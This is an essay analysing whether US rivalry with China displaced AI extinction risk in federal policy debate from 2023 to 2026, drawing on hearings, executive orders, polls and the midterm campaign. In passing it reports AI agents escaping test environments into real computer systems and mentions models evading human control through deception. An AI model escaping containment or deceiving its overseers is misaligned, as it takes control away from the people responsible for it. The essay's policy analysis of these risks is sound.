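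A small, checkable limit would be a better test than another general statement about human control. For example, each government could let the other's inspectors confirm that one large data center was running existing models and not training new ones. If China refused an equal exchange, the case against relying on an agreement would be much stronger. If it accepted, both countries would learn whether the inspections worked before risking much of their progress on them.

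## Did competition with China push extinction risk out of the debate?

Competition with China partly pushed extinction risk out of the debate. In 2025 the federal government largely stopped citing extinction risk as a reason to act on AI, and competition with China became its main theme. But extinction risk had been only one of several concerns in 2023, and the change of president probably did more to push it aside than competition with China did. The subject returned in 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. By December members of both parties were talking about it, though Congress had passed no law on it.

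A stronger version of the claim is that extinction risk was a leading reason for federal action in 2023, and that competition with China had replaced it by 2025. This is right only if extinction risk faded from the debate and competition with China caused it to fade. There is much better evidence that it faded than that competition caused this.

### What Washington worried about in 2023

Extinction risk became a mainstream political subject in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

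Governments acted within months. President Biden's October order defined risky models to include those that could evade human control through deception. Two days later Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

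Even then, many politicians cared more about issues other than extinction. When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee that May, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized three briefings for all senators and nine closed "AI Insight Forums," according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. One forum was about "doomsday scenarios." Others covered elections, jobs, privacy and copyright, and the last was about national security.

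China was already a frequent subject in Congress. Malley (2023) counted nearly 275 measures concerning China in roughly the first three months of that Congress, on subjects ranging from finance to intellectual property. According to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026), Ted Cruz had warned in 2016 that ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia could have grave implications for national security.

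### China in the 2023–2024 Senate hearings

The most detailed study of the early debate is Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. It covers about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then did a thematic analysis, sorting passages of testimony by recurring ideas.

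Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism." William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead." Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned them against adopting regulations China had put in place.

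Senators heard the China argument from the start, when Democrats held the Senate majority, and they heard it from companies that wanted light rules. Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't report how often each argument appeared, so the study can't show whether China came up more often than extinction, or whether the balance changed between the first hearing and the last.

The category is also broader than the race argument. Leach includes Senator Chris Coons's concern that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, but that concern is no reason to reject American safety rules. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models. In the passage Leach quotes, Blumenthal dismissed a pause in AI development because companies were in a "gold rush," not because of China.

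### The changes of 2025

Both governments renamed their safety institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or free speech. They didn't cite China as a reason for the change, and the institute kept funding research into how to keep control of advanced AI. The British case is therefore weak evidence that competition with China pushed extinction risk out of the debate.

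The American case is stronger. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." CAISI's new duties included looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology. It was to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, which left little room for extinction because nobody can demonstrate it in advance. But CAISI kept testing American models, and its comparisons of Chinese and American models fit the new mandate well.

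In February 2025, Vice President Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) described a "vibe shift" in Congress and called the race with China the dominant concern there. R Street favors light regulation, so it had reason to welcome the shift, but its analyst had just testified at three hearings and was well placed to notice it.

Congress still heard about extinction risk, including at a hearing about beating China. In June 2025, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said the race to superintelligence was unlike an ordinary contest between two nations, because "this is humanity against time and our own creation" (Beall 2025).

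Several members took this seriously. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought most of the hearing was rhetoric about democracies needing to win, but found some questions excellent.

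### How many members talk about each subject?

A yearly count of how often hearings and speeches mentioned China and extinction would largely answer this question. The closest substitute is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 snapshot that used Anthropic's Claude to search for public statements by every member of Congress and score them on several scales. One scale measured how much competition with China drove the member's position on AI.

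By this count, only about 20 of the 535 members of Congress took AGI seriously as a near prospect. Some of them, including Blumenthal, Bernie Sanders and Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, also discussed the danger of losing control of AI. The analysis describes two others, the Republicans Brett Guthrie and Rick Crawford, as concerned only with losing the race to China. Both parties were preoccupied with China. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members.

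An AI model assigned the scores based on whatever quotations it could find, so individual ratings may be wrong. The overall pattern is probably right, since members have good reason to publicize their views on China. But scores from a single point in time can't show that members had become less concerned about extinction risk. Most may never have been concerned about it.

By early 2026, politicians were citing China so routinely that some of them complained about it. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, worried at a January hearing that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy, Roll Call reports. Guthrie cited the AI race to support a bill waiving environmental rules for mineral refineries, and Andy Barr cited it to promote coal. Democrats such as Gregory Meeks cited it to demand tighter limits on chip exports. Participants at a March conference in Washington for lawmakers and technology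 executives agreed that the race had become an existential battle and mentioned China in nearly every session, according to Fortune (2026). In 2023, people in such discussions had often described AI itself as the existential danger.

### Was China the cause?

The change of president explains a lot on its own. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) note in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that Trump had promised to undo Biden's AI rules. The July 2024 Republican platform said Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and this passage didn't mention China. A Republican who disliked regulation and distrusted Biden's officials would have had enough reason to revoke the order even if China had no AI companies.

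DeepSeek's R1 model, released the same day, came too late to explain the revocation, though it probably helped to spread the China theme afterwards.

The role of lobbying is harder to assess. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* maintains that the race argument persists because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Abiri also dates the argument's rise to 2022, before the extinction statement, which fits poorly with the idea that it simply replaced talk of extinction. Companies also had influence in 2023, when several of their leaders were warning about extinction. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, though the paper elsewhere gives 21 witnesses. Lobbying can explain why a China argument was always available, but it doesn't by itself explain why officials found that argument so much more persuasive in 2025.

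The warnings of 2023 also seemed less urgent two years later. The pause letter had asked companies not to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, and they had since trained much more powerful ones without a disaster. This didn't refute the people who signed the letter, since most of them feared far more capable systems. But a politician with limited time could easily conclude that the warnings had been a false alarm, as David Sacks did in August 2025.

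Events in 2026 support this last explanation. The release of Kimi K3 in July made China look closer than ever, and fear of China grew. Extinction risk still got far more attention in the next two months than it had in 2025, because AI agents had begun to misbehave outside the laboratory. If fear of China had kept extinction risk off the agenda, the subject should have disappeared from the debate after the release.

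### How each fear fed the other

Someone who thinks AI could soon become powerful enough to kill everyone will naturally also worry about which government gets it first, so extinction risk and competition with China were never simply rival subjects. Some of Biden's officials had become keener to race because they believed AGI was near. Transformer, citing WIRED, names Jason Matheny as one of the people behind the 2022 chip controls. He had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

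Fear of extinction may also give AI developers a reason to race. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, wrote in September 2026 that developers think their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it. Common Dreams reports that he attributed this to commercial incentives and "a belief that they are in a race with other ..."

Some of the people most concerned about superintelligence helped make the race a national priority, and the Trump administration then kept that priority while dropping much of the concern. It is therefore misleading to describe the race argument as coming from outside and displacing safety. But officials who spend their meetings on how to beat China have less time for anything else, so Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has a point when she tells Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement."

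### The order Trump postponed

The best test of the China argument's influence came in May 2026. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The White House drafted an order for voluntary government testing of such models and invited technology executives to a signing on May 21.

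Trump called off the signing of the AI executive order a few hours beforehand. Binkley and O'Brien report that he told reporters he disliked parts of the text, that America was leading China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead." He added that the order "could have been a blocker," according to the Oval Office press report in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

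Other accounts give additional reasons:

- **Attendance.** Some of Nextgov's anonymous sources said several chief executives couldn't come. But some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.
- **A call from Sacks.** Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an official who said that Sacks phoned Trump that morning and "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly raised the industry's concern that voluntary review could harden into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead.
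- **Other executives.** Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also helped to persuade the White House, while OpenAI supported the order. Musk denied killing it, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).
- **Dislike of regulation.** One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers wanted."

Trump gave China as his reason in public, and Sacks apparently gave it to him as one reason in private. This is much firmer evidence than the anonymous remarks about scheduling, but it doesn't show that China was decisive, since a president who hates regulation might have accepted any respectable objection.

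Despite the objection, Trump signed an order on June 2, less than two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. Besides the cut in government access from 90 days to 30, BGR Group identifies only one notable change, which added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The draft already included the ban on mandatory licensing.

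The China argument and the lobbying around it led to a 12-day delay and a review period up to 60 days shorter. The government, which had campaigned against AI safety rules, still adopted a testing scheme. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach.

Extinction risk had little to do with any of this. The signed order, as reproduced in the Federal Register, deals with hacking and does not contain the words "China" or "extinction". Hacking, a danger that banks could understand and experts could measure, had moved the administration further in two months than warnings about human extinction had in three years. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order for a bigger step, a self-regulatory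 body for frontier companies, also stalled.

### Coxon's resignation

Members of Congress were already raising extinction risk by then. At a House roundtable in April 2026, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it raced to develop AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) also records the answer of Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, who didn't think AI would kill anyone at the table but wanted the government to seriously fund safety research.

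The subject reached a far larger audience on September 8, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

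Coxon had some claim to be impartial. He told Axios, in Mills's *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. He also said there sometimes felt like an "excessive paranoia of China" inside the industry, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

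His resignation is good evidence of what people at these companies believe, but weak evidence of how likely extinction is. The news spread so widely partly because Anthropic's models, as well as OpenAI's, had escaped from test environments that summer. Those escapes provided examples for a warning that had sounded like science fiction in 2023.

Coxon strengthened a movement that had already begun. Five days before Coxon resigned, Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called a first for a prominent American politician. Afterwards, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through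 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) found that lawmakers on both sides were proposing policies because they feared developers would lose control of frontier models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and rival executives called for a slower pace the same week.

### What voters thought

Polls show wide support for caution, but they say little about extinction. Roll Call cites three:

- In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 37 percent of respondents called American leadership in AI "critical."
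- In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 80 percent were concerned about AI. Seventy percent expected it to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier.
- In an NBC News poll from around the same time, 33 percent said neither party would handle AI well. Republicans had the confidence of 20 percent and Democrats of 19 percent.

A 2025 Gallup survey came closer to testing the race argument. It found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The public was evidently not demanding deregulation to win a race, though the question didn't mention China and the answers might have been different if it had.

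The Republican coalition was divided too. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that, days before Trump postponed his order, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the president's movement urged him to make testing mandatory. Fortune (2026) found that much of Trump's base favored regulation while technology billionaires lobbied against it.

### The midterm campaign

In April the pollster Dan Cassino told Roll Call that he hadn't seen candidates "running hard" on AI regulation and safety. He expected AI to matter mainly through electricity prices, which voters blamed partly on data centers. He thought talk of a race with China might make Republicans more willing to accept data centers, but noted that voters were not accepting higher prices in exchange for security in the war with Iran.

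Both sides had political committees with money behind them. Committees linked to Public First, a network that favors stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's support, had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had launched the opposing committee, Leading the Future. The researcher Molly White thought this contest reflected the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the spending may have had more to do with business than with views on extinction risk.

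By mid-September extinction risk was part of the campaign. In Michigan's close Senate race, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wanted to pause AI development. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, wrote that "the time to stop a crisis is yesterday." Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, identifies "it will let China get ahead" as that month's main argument against regulation, and describes growing agreement that companies should be able to switch off their products.

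### How much had changed by December 2026

Extinction risk had mostly returned to public debate, and opponents of regulation could no longer avoid discussing it. Speaker Johnson assured people, "You're not all going to be dead in 10 years." Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump told a conference by telephone that robots were not going to take over the world, and that he called the fears a hoax.

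In 2025 officials used the race argument to talk about something other than extinction, but in the autumn of 2026 they used it to answer people who feared extinction. "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots," Ted Cruz said, according to Phillips. Cruz was joking, but he conceded that the robots might be dangerous and still insisted on building them. He was also working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks at the time, so he evidently didn't think that competition with China ruled out every safeguard.

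Policy had changed much less than the debate. At the start of October Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Federal officials were testing frontier models more closely than they had in 2023, but mainly for hacking risks. Biden's order had required developers to report powerful new models and had covered loss of control, but in December 2026 no federal rule did either.
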